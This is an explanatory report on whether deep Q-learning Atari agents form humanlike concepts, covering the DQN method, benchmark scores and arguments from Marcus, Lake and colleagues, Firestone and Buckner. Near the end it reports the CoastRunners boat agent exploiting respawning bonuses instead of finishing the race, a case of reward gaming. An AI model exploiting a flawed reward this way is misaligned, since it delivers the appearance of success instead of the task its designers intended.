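# Do deep Q-learning systems learn humanlike concepts or only statistical regularities?

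## How deep Q-learning works and what it would mean to learn a concept

Deep Q-learning trains a neural network to play a game by trial and error. The network takes in the picture on the screen, estimates how many points each possible move will bring in the long run, and adjusts its estimates as points arrive. DeepMind, a London AI laboratory now owned by Google, introduced the method in 2013 with games for the Atari 2600, a home console from around 1980. These networks are called deep Q-networks, or DQNs, and on many Atari games they score as well as people or better. But people come to such a game with some idea of what a ball or an opponent is, and it is much less clear that a DQN ever acquires one.

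An early form of the question came from a reader of Kaj_Sotala's *What are concepts for, and how to deal with alien concepts* (2015), an essay on the discussion forum LessWrong. The reader had looked at a map of the internal states of DeepMind's network for Space Invaders, a game in which the player slides a ship along the bottom of the screen, shelters behind shields and shoots at rows of descending aliens. The reader wondered whether the network had the concepts of ship, shield, bullet or invader, or anything that corresponds to a *group* of invaders. The reader thought human players would surely adapt fast if the ship fired from the top of the screen to the bottom, and asked whether the network would too. The reader also asked what the network would predict next if someone played it a film in which the ship flew up and collided with the invaders.

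### States, rewards and Q-values

Reinforcement learning treats a game as a loop. At each step, the game is in some state *s*. The agent takes an action *a*, such as moving left or firing, and the game returns a reward *r* (the change in score) and a new state *s′*. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as it can over time, with later rewards counting for less. A reward *k* steps away counts for γ^k times its value, where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. The Atari experiments used γ = 0.99, so a point 100 decisions away counts for about 0.37 of a point. The agent made roughly fifteen decisions per second of game time, so 100 decisions took about seven seconds.

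The Q-value Q(s, a) is the discounted reward that the agent can expect if it takes action *a* in state *s* and plays as well as possible from then on. An agent with the correct Q-values would not need to plan, because it could look up the value of each available action and choose the action with the highest value.

Nobody hands the agent those values, so it has to estimate them, and Q-learning does this by comparing each estimate with a slightly better informed one. After every move the agent knows one more thing than before, namely the reward that actually came. The improved estimate, or target, is

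target = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

where the maximum runs over the actions *a′* available in the new state. Suppose the ship fires, an invader vanishes, and the reward is 1. In the new state the best action has an estimated value of 5.0. The target is then 1 + 0.99 × 5.0 = 5.95. If the agent's estimate for firing had been 5.5, it was too low by 0.45, and the update moves it up by some fraction of that error. With a step size of 0.1 the new estimate would be 5.545. When the game ends there is no next state, and the target is just the reward.

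In this example, only 1 of the 5.95 came from the game, and the other 4.95 is the agent's own estimate of future reward. Over many updates, the effect of real rewards spreads backwards through the chain of states, until moves that only prepare for a later success also have a high value.

### The deep Q-network

A table with one entry per state and action would serve for a small puzzle. For Atari it is hopeless, since the number of possible screens is enormous, and as Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out, separate entries would allow no generalisation from one situation to another. They replaced the table with a neural network that computes Q(s, a; θ) for any screen from a single set of weights θ. Training reduces the average of

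(target − Q(s, a; θ))²

so the error of 0.45 contributes about 0.2 to the loss. All screens share the weights, which means that a correction after one screen also shifts the estimates for others. This is the place to look for anything like a concept. If a correction after a bullet hits the ship on the left of the screen also improves the estimates for bullets on the right, the network is already handling the two as one kind of case.

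The 2013 version played seven games, beating all earlier learning methods on six and a human expert on three. Most people use "the DQN" to mean the 2015 version, which is also the one the LessWrong reader was asking about. *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, by Mnih and a larger group, presented that version in *Nature* in February 2015 and tested it on 49 games.

The network takes the last four frames as input, because a single frame does not show which way a bullet is moving. Each frame is first converted to grey and shrunk to 84 × 84 pixels, so the network receives no colour information. The input passes through three convolutional layers, then a layer of 512 units, then one output per action. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) puts the total at about 1.5 million weights.

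A convolutional layer slides small filters over the whole image, so a pattern produces the same response wherever it appears. Amii's *The Success of DQN in Shallow RL*, an article from a Canadian AI institute, illustrates the benefit. The agent can learn that projectiles are bad without being hit at every possible position, because it can pick up the relative rule that a pixel above the green pixel of the player's ship means trouble anywhere on the screen. That goes some way towards a concept of a bullet. It also suggests why the ship that fires downward is such a good test. When the ship is at the top, the danger comes from below, and sliding a filter across the screen does not turn a rule about "above" into a rule about "below".

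Two further devices keep the training stable. A replay memory stores the last million transitions, each a record of a state, the action, the reward and the next state. The network trains on random batches of 32 from this store instead of on its latest experience alone. Mnih and colleagues explain that otherwise, if moving left currently looks best, the agent spends its time on the left, its new data come from there, and its estimates can diverge. The other device is the target network, a copy of the network that computes the targets. Its weights stay fixed until the program refreshes them every 10,000 steps. Without the separate copy, each update to the network would also shift the targets.

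During training, the agent at first chooses every action at random, and later one in ten, so that it keeps trying moves its current estimates would rule out. The designers also clipped the rewards, so that every gain counts as 1 and every loss as −1. This let them use the same settings for every game, but it also meant that the agent couldn't tell a large reward from a small one during training. A full run takes 200 million frames, or about 39 days of uninterrupted play.

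*Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, calls learning a policy directly from pixels, without hand-crafted features, a major achievement. DeepMind used the same architecture and settings for 49 games but trained the weights from scratch for each one, so the common claim that "the same network plays 49 games" is misleading. Whatever one network learned about the ball in Pong was not available to the network that played Breakout.

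The loss contains a reward, a discount factor and the estimates for two successive screens, but no term for a ship, a shield or a bullet. The data doesn't label these objects either, and the network has no access to the emulator's internal state. A DQN could still learn concepts of objects, because training tends to strengthen features that help distinguish good actions from bad ones, and a bullet's position is very plausibly such a feature. But nothing in training pushes the network to distinguish objects as such. Two objects that call for the same move can share a representation, and an object that never affects the score can go unrepresented.

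This also partly answers the question about the film of the colliding ship. DQN is model-free, meaning it learns action values without building an explicit model of how the game unfolds. It outputs a value for each action and does not predict the next picture, but the values may still contain some implicit knowledge of what tends to happen next.

### What the scores measure

Scores in different games are on different scales, so the DeepMind group converted them into a human-normalised score:

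normalised score = 100 × (agent − random) / (human − random)

Scores are scaled so that random play gets 0% and a professional games tester gets 100%. In Space Invaders, random play scored 148.0, the tester 1652.3 and the DQN 1975.5. The DQN therefore beat random play by 1827.5 points and the tester beat it by 1504.3, which gives the DQN a score of 121%. The figures below are from the tables of van Hasselt and colleagues, for up to five minutes of play.

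| Game | Random play | Human tester | DQN | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.7 | 31.8 | 401.2 | 1327% |
| Pong | −20.7 | 9.3 | 18.9 | 132% |
| Space Invaders | 148.0 | 1652.3 | 1975.5 | 121% |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 307.3 | 15693.4 | 2311.0 | 13% |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0.0 | 4366.7 | 0.0 | 0% |

The median over the 49 games was 93.5%. The mean was 241.1%, pulled up by a few games like Breakout. In *From Pixels to Actions*, DeepMind's plain-language account, Kumaran and Hassabis (2015) report that DQN beat earlier machine learning methods in 43 of the 49 games and passed 75% of the tester's level in more than half.

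The zeros and the 13% are old news for the field as a whole. By 2020, as *Learning to Play* notes, another agent had succeeded in 57 Atari games. The yardstick has lasted better, and *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) still compares its agents by human-normalised score. But the yardstick measures play in the very game on which the network trained. It compares results, and a person and a network can reach the same result from very different starting points. Kumaran and Hassabis make this point about Breakout: a person learns it quickly because they already know how a ball bounces off a wall, while the network has only the pixels, the paddle and the score. (Even DQN's most famous trick, tunnelling through the wall in Breakout, has rival explanations.)

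A network can score well even when its Q-values are wrong. The maximum in the target tends to select actions the network overrates, which biases its estimates upwards. Van Hasselt and colleagues show that if all *m* actions are equally good and the errors are spread evenly between −1 and 1, the action with the highest estimate is overrated by (m − 1)/(m + 1) on average, which is 0.6 for four actions and about 0.9 for eighteen. When they compared DQN's estimates with the rewards it went on to collect, they found overestimation in all 49 games. In Pong the network still played optimally, because choosing a move depends only on the order of the values. In Asterix and Wizard of Wor the overestimation was extreme, and scores fell when it began. One should therefore be at least as careful about inferring good concepts from good play as about inferring accurate Q-values.

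### What having a concept could mean

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* treats it as fairly uncontroversial that concepts are the building blocks of thoughts and that they matter for categorisation, inference, memory, learning and decision-making. Philosophers still dispute what sort of thing a concept is and what a theory of concepts has to explain. Answering the question about DQNs does not require settling these disputes, because much of the disagreement about DQNs comes from failing to distinguish several abilities of different strength.

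The weakest sense is *sorting*. A network has the concept of a bullet in this sense if some part of it responds differently when a bullet is heading for the ship than when none is. It would be surprising if a network that plays Space Invaders well failed this test. But a thermostat sorts too, so sorting alone doesn't show that a network has humanlike concepts.

*Stability* further requires that the network's response stay the same under changes that make no difference to what a bullet is, such as a wider bullet, a lighter shade of grey, or a different background. A person hardly notices such changes. A network that dodges only bullets of exactly the trained width and brightness has learned something narrower than our concept.

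The strongest demand is *reuse*. Someone who has the concept of a bullet can take it into a game with new rules, or draw conclusions from it that no one taught them. For example, if the ship fires downward, they can work out that the enemies' bullets will now come up. People who say that a DQN lacks "real" concepts usually have reuse in mind, while those who reply that it obviously distinguishes bullets from shields are usually talking about sorting, so both can be right. In the rest of this report, a humanlike concept must pick out roughly what the human concept picks out, hold up under irrelevant change, and be available for new tasks.

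In *Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks*, Shea (2021), a philosopher at the University of London, explains why a network might be good at sorting but bad at reuse. He describes a basic deep network as a large collection of input–output dispositions. One region of possible images leads to the output "train" and another to "cherry", and knowing the right response to trains is almost no help in working out the right response to cherries. He calls such steps *content-specific* because their reliability depends entirely on the particular contents of the input and output. By contrast, an inference like "all sparrows fly, Abe is a sparrow, therefore Abe flies" works equally well for robins, because the procedure is the same for any subject matter.

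On Shea's account, human concepts are used in both content-specific and general thinking. Going from a certain arrangement of shapes and textures to the thought *that's a cat* is a content-specific step, which deep networks probably model well. The same concept can then be used in general reasoning about cats, or about anything cats have in common with other things. Shea argues that much of the usefulness of concepts comes from connecting these two kinds of thinking.

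The relative rule about pixels above the ship works because enemy fire in Space Invaders comes from above, but nothing in it would help to derive the matching rule for a ship at the top of the screen. Shea extends his description to deep reinforcement learning, where the network learns a mapping from inputs to the values of states or actions. He adds that these systems respond quickly once trained but need a great deal of data, and cope badly when the value of an outcome changes. DQN stores explicit past episodes in its replay memory, but it uses them only during training. When the network plays, it maps the screen to values and chooses the action with the highest value. Shea contrasts basic networks with episodic agents, which look up stored situations *while* deciding and weight each one by its similarity to the present. These agents compute similarity in the same way whatever the situations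 contain.

This is a reason to expect trouble with reuse, but it does not prove that there will be any. Shea says it is an empirical question which steps in a trained network are content-specific, and that there was relatively little research on it. He also cites evidence that networks can learn general procedures when the task and architecture encourage it. A trained network is also more than a look-up table, because later layers can use what an earlier layer computes many times.

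### Which regularities, and how far they hold

Concepts can be learned from statistical regularities, so the title question, taken literally, poses a false choice. A child who learns *dog* from a few dozen dogs is learning from statistics, and so is a physicist who derives a law from measurements. Everything a DQN learns comes from correlations between screens, actions and rewards, but that doesn't settle whether it has learned concepts.

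The real disagreement is about *which* regularities a network learns and how far they extend. Several could predict points in Space Invaders. "A bullet on course for the ship means fewer points to come" holds as long as the rules stay the same, whatever the graphics. "A pixel right above the ship means fewer points to come" holds as long as the enemies are overhead. "Left, left, fire pays off just after the start" might hold only for one opening. All of these can fit the training data, and a score from the same game may not show which ones the network has learned. The third kind has appeared in another sort of system. Mnih and colleagues mention that networks produced by an evolutionary method called HyperNEAT, after repeated training on identical deterministic sequences, exploited design flaws in several Atari games.

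A *shortcut* is a decision rule that succeeds on the training cases by relying on a cue other than the intended one. For example, a pupil who notices that the longest option in a teacher's multiple-choice tests is nearly always correct can get excellent marks without knowing the subject. A *distribution shift* is a difference between the cases a learner trained on and the cases it meets later. A shortcut works until the distribution shifts, as it does for the pupil when a new teacher writes the test. But a learner can also fail after a shift without having taken a shortcut. A driver who has only ever driven on the right may understand cars and roads well and still look the wrong way at the first junction in Britain. A failure after a shift is therefore fairly weak evidence of a shortcut until one knows what else the shift changed.

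Van Hasselt and colleagues tested the DQN under a mild shift in starting positions. They were concerned that a network could memorise a sequence of moves in a deterministic game with a single starting point. The usual evaluation guards against this only by starting with up to 30 idle moves and adding a little randomness, so they also compared agents from 100 positions per game taken from a human expert's play. DQN's median score from these positions was 47.5%, about half its 93.5% under the usual conditions.

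This comparison is imperfect evidence against DQN because the episodes could last 30 minutes instead of five, the human and random baselines were different, and the DQN figures for the two conditions come from two different papers. The median also hides large differences between games. Space Invaders went from 121% to 99% and Breakout from 1327% to 1149%, while Up and Down fell from 93% to 28% and Asterix from 70% to just below random play. A memorised sequence of moves would be useless from an unfamiliar position, so in Space Invaders and Breakout at least, the network must have learned something more general. The test cannot show how much more general, because every starting position still has the same shapes and rules, and in Space Invaders the ship is still at the bottom.

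People have drawn three different conclusions from this kind of evidence. Some hold that DQNs and similar systems learn only patterns that predict reward in the version of the game they trained on and may not hold elsewhere. Others blame the failures on narrow training or unfair tests, and see them as no more a sign of missing concepts than the driver's trouble in Britain. A third group thinks the networks do form real concepts, which differ from ours because the network's world consists of pixels, moves and points.

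## The case that the systems learn only regularities of their training games

Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University who has criticised neural networks since the 1990s, rejects the claim that DeepMind's Atari agents learn concepts. His main example is Breakout, where the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks and scores whenever a brick vanishes. A trained DQN tends to open a gap at one end of the wall so that the ball slips through and knocks out bricks from behind. Kumaran and Hassabis call this one of DQN's "surprisingly far-sighted strategies". A widely circulated video even claimed that after 240 minutes of training the system "realizes" that tunnelling is the best way to beat the game.

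Marcus (2018), in *Deep Learning*, replies that it has realised no such thing. He thinks it has no understanding of what a tunnel or a wall is, and has only learned what to do in particular, heavily practised situations. Laid out in steps, his argument is roughly this:

1. People say the Breakout agent realised that tunnelling through the wall works, which credits it with concepts of a wall and a tunnel.
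2. Agents of this kind fail after small changes to the game, such as a paddle at a different height or an extra wall in the middle of the screen.
3. A player with a robust concept of a wall would cope with such changes.
4. So the agent has no such concept, and people who credit it with one are guilty of *overattribution*.

Marcus borrows the term "overattribution" from comparative psychology, the study of animal minds. For example, an audience overattributes if it decides that a horse can do sums because the horse stops tapping its hoof at the right number, but the horse is only watching its trainer.

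The tunnel is easy to explain without a concept of a tunnel. Once the ball is behind the wall, it hits bricks in quick succession. Suppose it will hit ten of them, one every five decisions, starting 50 decisions from now. With DQN's discount factor of 0.99 and one point per brick, that burst is worth about 4.9 points today, while a single brick at the same distance is worth only 0.6. Training spreads this value backwards, first to screens with an open gap, then to screens where the gap is nearly open, and then to the paddle moves that send the ball to that end of the wall. The network could learn to tunnel simply because pictures with a deep notch at the edge tend to come before a lot of points. This doesn't rule out the concept, because people also tunnel because it scores points, and the behaviour looks the same whether or not the player represents the notch as a way *through* something.

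Marcus therefore needs the evidence from changed games, but his argument has a gap there. The team at the company Vicarious that made the Breakout changes he cites (Kansky et al.) tested A3C, a later and more efficient DeepMind method, rather than DQN. He also mentions similar results from his own start-up in a slalom game, without giving details, and adversarial attacks by Huang and others, whose targets did include DQN.

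The claim that a player with the concept would cope also needs qualifying. If someone raised the paddle, a practised human player would probably miss a few balls and then adjust. A network with frozen weights can't adjust, and its misses might show that it tied joystick moves too closely to one paddle height, which is a different fault from not knowing what a wall is. The extra wall in the middle of the screen is a better test of the concept Marcus means.

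His standard for a concept is fairly demanding. His example is the invented word *schmister*, for a sister over the age of 10 but under 21. Anyone who hears the definition can immediately say whether they have a schmister, or whether their parents do. He argues that people can do this because they represent abstract relationships between something like the variables of algebra, and that deep learning had no mechanism for learning abstractions from a definition. He is asking for what the previous section called stability and reuse. He could accept that a DQN distinguishes screens with a notch from screens without one and still reject the word "realizes".

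### Frostbite and the list of new goals

Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016), in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, argue for a similar conclusion from a different game, Frostbite, in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes. Landing on a white floe adds a piece to the igloo and turns the floe blue, and blue floes add nothing. Fish are worth extra points, the water and polar bears are fatal, and the player has to get into the finished igloo before time runs out.

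DQN trained on about 924 hours of Frostbite and replayed each frame about eight more times on average, yet it reached less than 10% of the professional tester's level. The tester had practiced for about two hours. Later, improved versions of DQN reached 83% and 96%, but they still needed a great deal of play. One was at 46% after 231 hours and below 3.5% after two hours, when random play gets about 1.5%. Two of the researchers watched about two minutes of expert play on YouTube and then tried the game. Within 20 minutes of practice, each had scored well above the tester's average of 4335 points in at least one game.

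Lake and colleagues favour an explanation based on two kinds of learning. In *pattern recognition*, a learner discovers features shared by situations of similar value. In *model-building*, it works out what the things in its world are and how they affect each other, and can then use the model to explain what happened, imagine what could have happened instead, and plan. They think people build models and DQN recognises patterns, but they claim only that the learning curves suggest different kinds of knowledge, different ways of learning, or both.

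Their more interesting evidence, I think it is fair to say for anyone who cares about concepts, is a list of goals that a person who knows Frostbite could take on without more practice:

- get the lowest possible score
- get as close as possible to 300 points without going over
- beat a friend, but only just, so as not to embarrass them
- touch every ice floe on the screen once and only once
- die as quickly as possible
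- teach a friend to play efficiently

A DQN can't take on any of these goals, because the only way to give it a new one is to change the reward and train it again. It can't aim for the lowest score by choosing the action with the lowest Q-value, because every Q-value assumes good play from the next move onwards. An action therefore gets a very low value only if it does damage that good play can't repair. The Q-values are no use for touching each floe exactly once.

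The list is a good reason to deny that DQN as a whole can use concepts the way people do, but a much weaker reason to think that no part of the network tracks floes. A network could have units that track every floe and bird on the screen and still fail every item on the list, because its only outputs are action values for one fixed goal. Lake and colleagues say that DQN "probably" doesn't parse the screen into stable objects, but they also admit that it is hard to tell how a network solves a task. They also predicted that new colours or new goals "would have devastating consequences" for a DQN that hadn't been trained on them, but they cited no experiment.

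### How people learn such games

Some of the same group soon collected a better sample than two researchers playing one game. For *Human Learning in Atari* (2017), Tsividis, Pouncy and colleagues recruited people online who had not played the game they were given. They assigned 71 people to Frostbite and 18 or 19 each to Venture, Amidar and Stargunner, told them only which keys to use, and asked them to play for at least 15 minutes. They compared these players with published results for Double DQN, an improved version of DQN. They chose two games where the network eventually beats people and two where it doesn't.

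People scored above random play within the first minute. In three of the four games they reached the level of DeepMind's tester within 15 minutes, and in all four they took only a few minutes to pass the score the network had reached after 115 hours. In Frostbite and Venture they also passed its score after 920 hours. The curves make people look somewhat better than they were, because each point shows a participant's best score so far, while the tester's level is an average over many games.

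In a second experiment the group asked what makes people so fast at Frostbite. One set of participants played a version with the birds, fish, crabs and clams blurred into generic blobs. Another read the original instruction manual first, and another watched a decent game lasting under a minute and a half. The average scores in the first game were:

| Condition | Participants | First-game score |
|---|---|---|
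| Normal | 71 | 356 |
| Blurred animals | 63 | 417 |
| Watched another player | 72 | 1144 |
| Read the manual | 72 | 1848 |

The blurring made no significant difference. Tsividis and colleagues conclude that knowing about real birds and fish hardly helps, and that people rely on more general expectations that the world contains objects, that objects have discoverable properties, and that they are worth exploring. The manual matters for the dispute about DQN because it gives readers no moves to copy, whereas someone who watches a good player might just copy what they see. Readers have to turn sentences about floes and igloos into a way of playing, which looks very much like reuse.

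Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, tried to deprive people of the prior knowledge that a network lacks. They built a game with ladders, spikes, an enemy, a key and a door, then redrew it to hide particular kinds of information without changing the rules or layout. A different group of 120 people played each version.

| What the redrawn game did | Minutes to finish | Deaths |
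|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original) | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Replaced objects with plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Swapped meanings (enemies as coins, ladders as fire) | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Filled free space with textures like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Also made every platform and ladder look different | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| Hid the plain blocks among decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| Hid all of these cues at once | 20 | 40 |

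With everything hidden, players moved almost at random. So many gave up that the researchers had to raise the pay from $1 to $2.25, and many reported that they could finish only by memorising the game.

The full game was too hard for the learning agents of the time, so Dubey and colleagues compared people with an agent on a smaller one. The agent was a deep RL agent with an added reward for curiosity, not a DQN, and the averages include only runs that succeeded. It took about as long on the original game as on versions that hid the objects, their meanings or where one could walk. It needed nearly twice as many steps only when similar things no longer looked similar, which the researchers attributed to its convolutional layers. In a simple pair of games, new textures raised the human average from 3,000 key presses to 6,500, while the agent needed about 4 million for either game.

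Plain blocks made the game harder for people, while blurring the animals in Frostbite did not, but the blurring left the water, floes and igloo recognisable, whereas the blocks hid which object was the key and which the door. Nearly everyone fetched the key first in the original game, but only 42 of 120 did when both were plain blocks. Both studies also found that the most useful knowledge is quite general. People lost more time when they couldn't see which things were objects than when they couldn't see what the objects were.

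### Whether slow learning shows a lack of concepts

These results strongly suggest that people bring concepts to a new game and use them immediately, but they don't show what a DQN has learned by the end of its training. A reviewer of an early draft raised this issue with Lake and colleagues, noting that people come to Frostbite after years of solving problems with overlapping structure, while DQN starts from scratch, so the two may not be solving the same task. Lake and colleagues agreed and said this was another way of putting their own point, that people never start from scratch and machines meant to learn like people shouldn't either.

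That is a reasonable answer if the aim is to build such machines, but it concedes a good deal on the question of concepts, because how fast someone learns is not a reliable guide to what they have learned. A person who took five years to understand what a fork is in chess may understand it just as well as a prodigy who took an afternoon. The players in the fully masked game are an even better example. They were slow, explored at random and got through by memorising, even though they all knew what a ladder is, because they couldn't connect that knowledge to the screen.

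Nineteen researchers at DeepMind, several of whom had worked on DQN, also replied to Lake's group in *Building Machines that Learn and Think for Themselves* (Botvinick, Barrett et al., 2017). They accept that humanlike intelligence depends on rich internal models and prior knowledge. But they want agents to learn their own models, with as little hand-engineering as possible, because nobody can write down in advance everything that might matter about human dialogue or Japanese cuisine. Even for Frostbite this would be daunting, given everything people know about igloos, cold water and polar bears. When Lake's group objects that a network needs a lot of pretraining, they answer that a hand-built model also relies on pretraining, in the form of its builder's past experience.

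Botvinick and colleagues also defend model-free learning, the family DQN belongs to. They point out that people rely on it a great deal, and that better exploration and better use of memory had already reduced its need for data since the first DQN. This weakens any argument that rests on DQN's 924 hours of play. But they nowhere claim that DQN had learned what an igloo is. They defend the prospects of learning, and mostly do not dispute the description of DQN as a pattern recogniser. *Ingredients of intelligence* (2017), the reply from Lake's group to its commentators, likewise says that the disagreement is about where the ingredients come from and how they are structured, and reports that many commentators found the list helpful.

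### High scores without learned features

Neither slow learning nor high scores can settle whether DQN learns humanlike concepts. In *State of the Art Control of Atari Games Using Shallow Reinforcement Learning*, Liang, Machado and colleagues (2015) asked how much of DQN's success came from what the network learned and how much from assumptions its designers had built into it. They wrote some of those assumptions into a fixed set of features and gave these to an agent that could not learn new ones.

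Their agent first divides the screen into *blobs*, patches of a single colour. It records where the blobs are, how far apart blobs of any two colours are, and how far each blob is from where the blobs of each colour were five frames earlier. Each feature is either present or absent, such as "a yellow blob two tiles above a green one". The value of an action is then a weighted sum,

Q(s, a) = θ₁φ₁(s, a) + θ₂φ₂(s, a) + …

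where the features φ follow the same recipe in every game and learning changes only the weights θ. There are about 115 million possible features, though most never occur. All the agent can learn is how many points each feature is worth.

In Pong, an agent using the best earlier features of this general type lost by about 19 points. With relative positions alone, the agent won by about 5. With longer training, relative positions and movement together brought the winning margin to 18.9, the same as DQN's, and blobs raised it to 20.1. Liang and colleagues then ran their agent 24 times on each of the 49 games and compared the median run with DQN's published result. Their agent did better in 21 games. They judge it competitive with DQN but probably slightly worse overall.

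The comparison is rough because DeepMind had published only one training run per game and had picked the best weights from it, while the simple agent had the advantage of seeing colours. Still, playing as well as a person does not show that a system has learned concepts, since an agent that learned no representations did about as well across many games.

This doesn't show that DQN learned no concepts. The fixed features already encode crude concepts of an object and of one thing being above another, so one could equally conclude that rough object concepts are enough for much of Atari and that the designers supplied them here. In Breakout, the game with the tunnel, the simple agent averaged 47 points to DQN's 401. Liang and colleagues observe that DQN does well in games that require a view of the whole screen, which pairs of blobs can't easily provide. What DQN learned about the wall was more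 than these features could express. Marlos Machado, who worked on the study, suggests in Amii's article that the higher scores of DQN's successors point to better learned representations.

In Frostbite, by contrast, the simple agent scored several times as much as DQN, although it had no causal model. DQN's poor score there is therefore weak evidence that it lacked the kind of model Lake and colleagues describe. This objection does not affect their list of new goals, which does not depend on the score.

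### What the position predicts

If Marcus and Lake's group are right about DQN, a trained network with frozen weights should play badly when someone recolours or moves the objects, even if the change makes the game no harder for a person. Changes to the picture too small to matter to a person should also be able to alter its moves. Training on many versions of a game should help mainly with versions that fall between the training versions, because Marcus distinguishes *interpolation* between known examples, which he thinks networks do well, from *extrapolation* beyond them. Agents whose input already identifies the objects should do better. Marcus mentions one such system, schema networks, which handled several Breakout variations but apparently could not play as wide a range of games as DQN.

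If this position is right, a DQN should also contain no representation of the ball that stays the same across backgrounds and positions and guides the paddle. Finding one would be a more serious problem for Marcus than any score. It would be less of a problem for Lake and colleagues, who say that learned networks can in principle build models and that future ones may well have something like intuitive physics. Marcus also describes his complaints as limits of deep learning "thus far". A newer agent that passes these tests would show that neural networks can learn such concepts, but not that the Breakout agent had learned them.

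## The case that the failures are incidental

Marcus's argument depends on inferring that the agent has no concept of a wall from the fact that it fails when the paddle moves. One can accept every failure he describes and still reject that inference. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, the psychologist Chaz Firestone (2020) argues that people who compare humans with machines make this kind of inference too quickly, because they neglect the distinction between performance and competence that psychologists rely on when they study infants and animals. Most of his examples are image classifiers, networks that label pictures, but he also touches on agents that play games.

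### Competence and performance

*Competence* is what a system knows, meaning the internal rules and states that explain an ability. *Performance* is what the system does when prompted to use that knowledge. The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction in 1965. A native English speaker occasionally says "swimmed" or gets lost in a sentence with several nested clauses because attention and working memory are limited, but still knows English grammar. If the same person can't follow a sentence of Mandarin, however, they lack the knowledge.

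Babies drop their favourite toys as if they didn't know that things fall. But they also have poor control of their hands, so psychologists tried a test that doesn't require using them. They showed babies objects that either rested on a surface or floated without support, and the babies looked longer at the floating ones, as if surprised.

The distinction can also confirm a difference. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers don't learn to speak, but that may only be because they have the wrong vocal tract. So researchers raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, in a human family and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some signs and short phrases but never the grammar. Firestone thinks this makes it safer to conclude that chimpanzees lack the competence for language, since the vocal tract can't explain Nim's failure.

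### Fair comparisons

One way to make a comparison between people and machines fair is to give the machine human limits. When researchers put a model of the retina in front of several classifiers, the changes to an image needed to make them call a cat a dog also made the cat look doglike to people. Firestone suggests that human limits might matter in games too. Some agents always see the whole map and react faster than any person could, which may explain some of the moves that experts find nonsensical. A DQN can also respond to a new screen within about a fifteenth of a second, so some of its odd play in Breakout might come from its quick reactions.

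The reverse approach is to give people the machine's limits. A classifier has to choose one of its fixed labels even for a meaningless pattern, and people restricted to the same labels agree with it more often than chance. Dubey and colleagues did something similar for game-playing, though for another purpose, with a fully masked game in which people moved almost at random.

A fair comparison between people and networks sometimes requires different materials for each. Ullman and colleagues tested people to find patches of photographs, such as part of an aeroplane, that were just large enough to recognise. When the patches shrank slightly further, people's accuracy dropped sharply, while networks' accuracy on the same patches fell only gradually. Ullman and colleagues concluded that human vision relies on discrete features in a way that machine vision does not. But when another group chose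 patches by testing a network, the network's accuracy dropped just as suddenly. Firestone grants that needing different patches is itself a difference, though he considers it a shallower one.

A fair version of the Breakout test is harder to specify. Raising the paddle slightly is a tiny change for a person who has handled bats, trays and computer mice, but it might be a large one for an agent that has only seen the paddle at one height. Following Firestone's proposals would mean matching the size of the change for both, but they don't include a way to measure that size for a network.

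### An inflated picture of people

The philosopher Cameron Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, adds that we often get the human side of the comparison wrong. He uses the term *anthropofabulation* for defining an ability in human terms and then exaggerating how well people meet that definition. In animal research, for example, sceptics compared children sitting on a familiar carer's lap with chimpanzees tested by strangers behind Plexiglas, and overlooked how much the children's surroundings helped them. Buckner finds the same bias in four common criticisms of deep networks, which he traces to Marcus and to Lake and colleagues.

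**Networks need too much data.** AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, trained on more than 160,000 recorded human games and then played over 100 million matches against itself. Lee Sedol, the champion it defeated, could not have played more than 50,000 in his life. Buckner replies that we undercount human examples. We might count a baby's ten minutes with a new toy as one example. But at ten to twelve images per second, the baby gets 6,000 to 7,200 views of the toy, and the brain replays and recombines them during sleep and daydreaming. He thinks tens of thousands would be a fairer count than one.

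Counting experience in images still leaves DQN with hundreds of times more than the tester, because DQN's 924 hours of Frostbite, replays included, have to be counted in the same way as the tester's two. The defence therefore has to rely on what the tester learned outside the game. Buckner makes this point about handwriting, where people can learn a new character from one example, but only after years of reading and writing. He doesn't think we can fairly count such feats against networks until we know how much earlier experience the feats require.

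Buckner questions whether adversarial examples discredit neural networks. He argues that a network's classification of an altered image may not be a mistake, because the features behind it can be genuinely predictive. He also distinguishes looking *like* a duck, as an inkblot might, from looking as if it *is* a duck, a distinction these classifiers were not trained to make.

Buckner answers the objection that nobody can interpret these systems by arguing that people aren't very transparent either. In experiments on choice blindness, people pick one of several options, and the experimenter then hands them a different one and asks why they chose it. Most give a reason, often without noticing the swap. He also discusses a system that explained a network's moves in the Atari game Frogger with remarks human players had made in similar situations. People preferred these remarks to more accurate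 accounts of how the network chose, though the remarks had no causal link to its choices. Similarly, a Breakout player who says "I was making a tunnel" clearly has the concept of a tunnel, but the remark alone doesn't prove that the concept guided their play.

**They exploit the reward instead of solving the problem.** An agent trained by OpenAI on the boat-racing game CoastRunners learned to circle and collect bonuses that kept reappearing, and it never finished the race. Buckner compares the agent to Fallout 4 players who spent twelve hours building and dismantling statues of a baseball player because each one earned them a few experience points. We blame the game's design for this behavior rather than the players' understanding of the game, and the programmers patch it.

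The comparison shows that a player can understand a game and still exploit a bad reward, but not that the boat agent understood its game. Someone building statues in Fallout could switch to the story if a friend asked, whereas the boat agent had no way to act on such a request. Lake and colleagues were looking for this kind of flexibility when they listed new goals for Frostbite.

Buckner sets aside the complaints that networks can't form new combinations of concepts on the fly, can't distinguish causes from correlations, and transfer badly to radically different tasks, calling these open empirical questions. His article is a good reply to people who infer a lack of concepts from slow learning. It is a much weaker reply to Marcus's argument from altered games, because the complaints it sets aside are the ones most closely connected to reuse.

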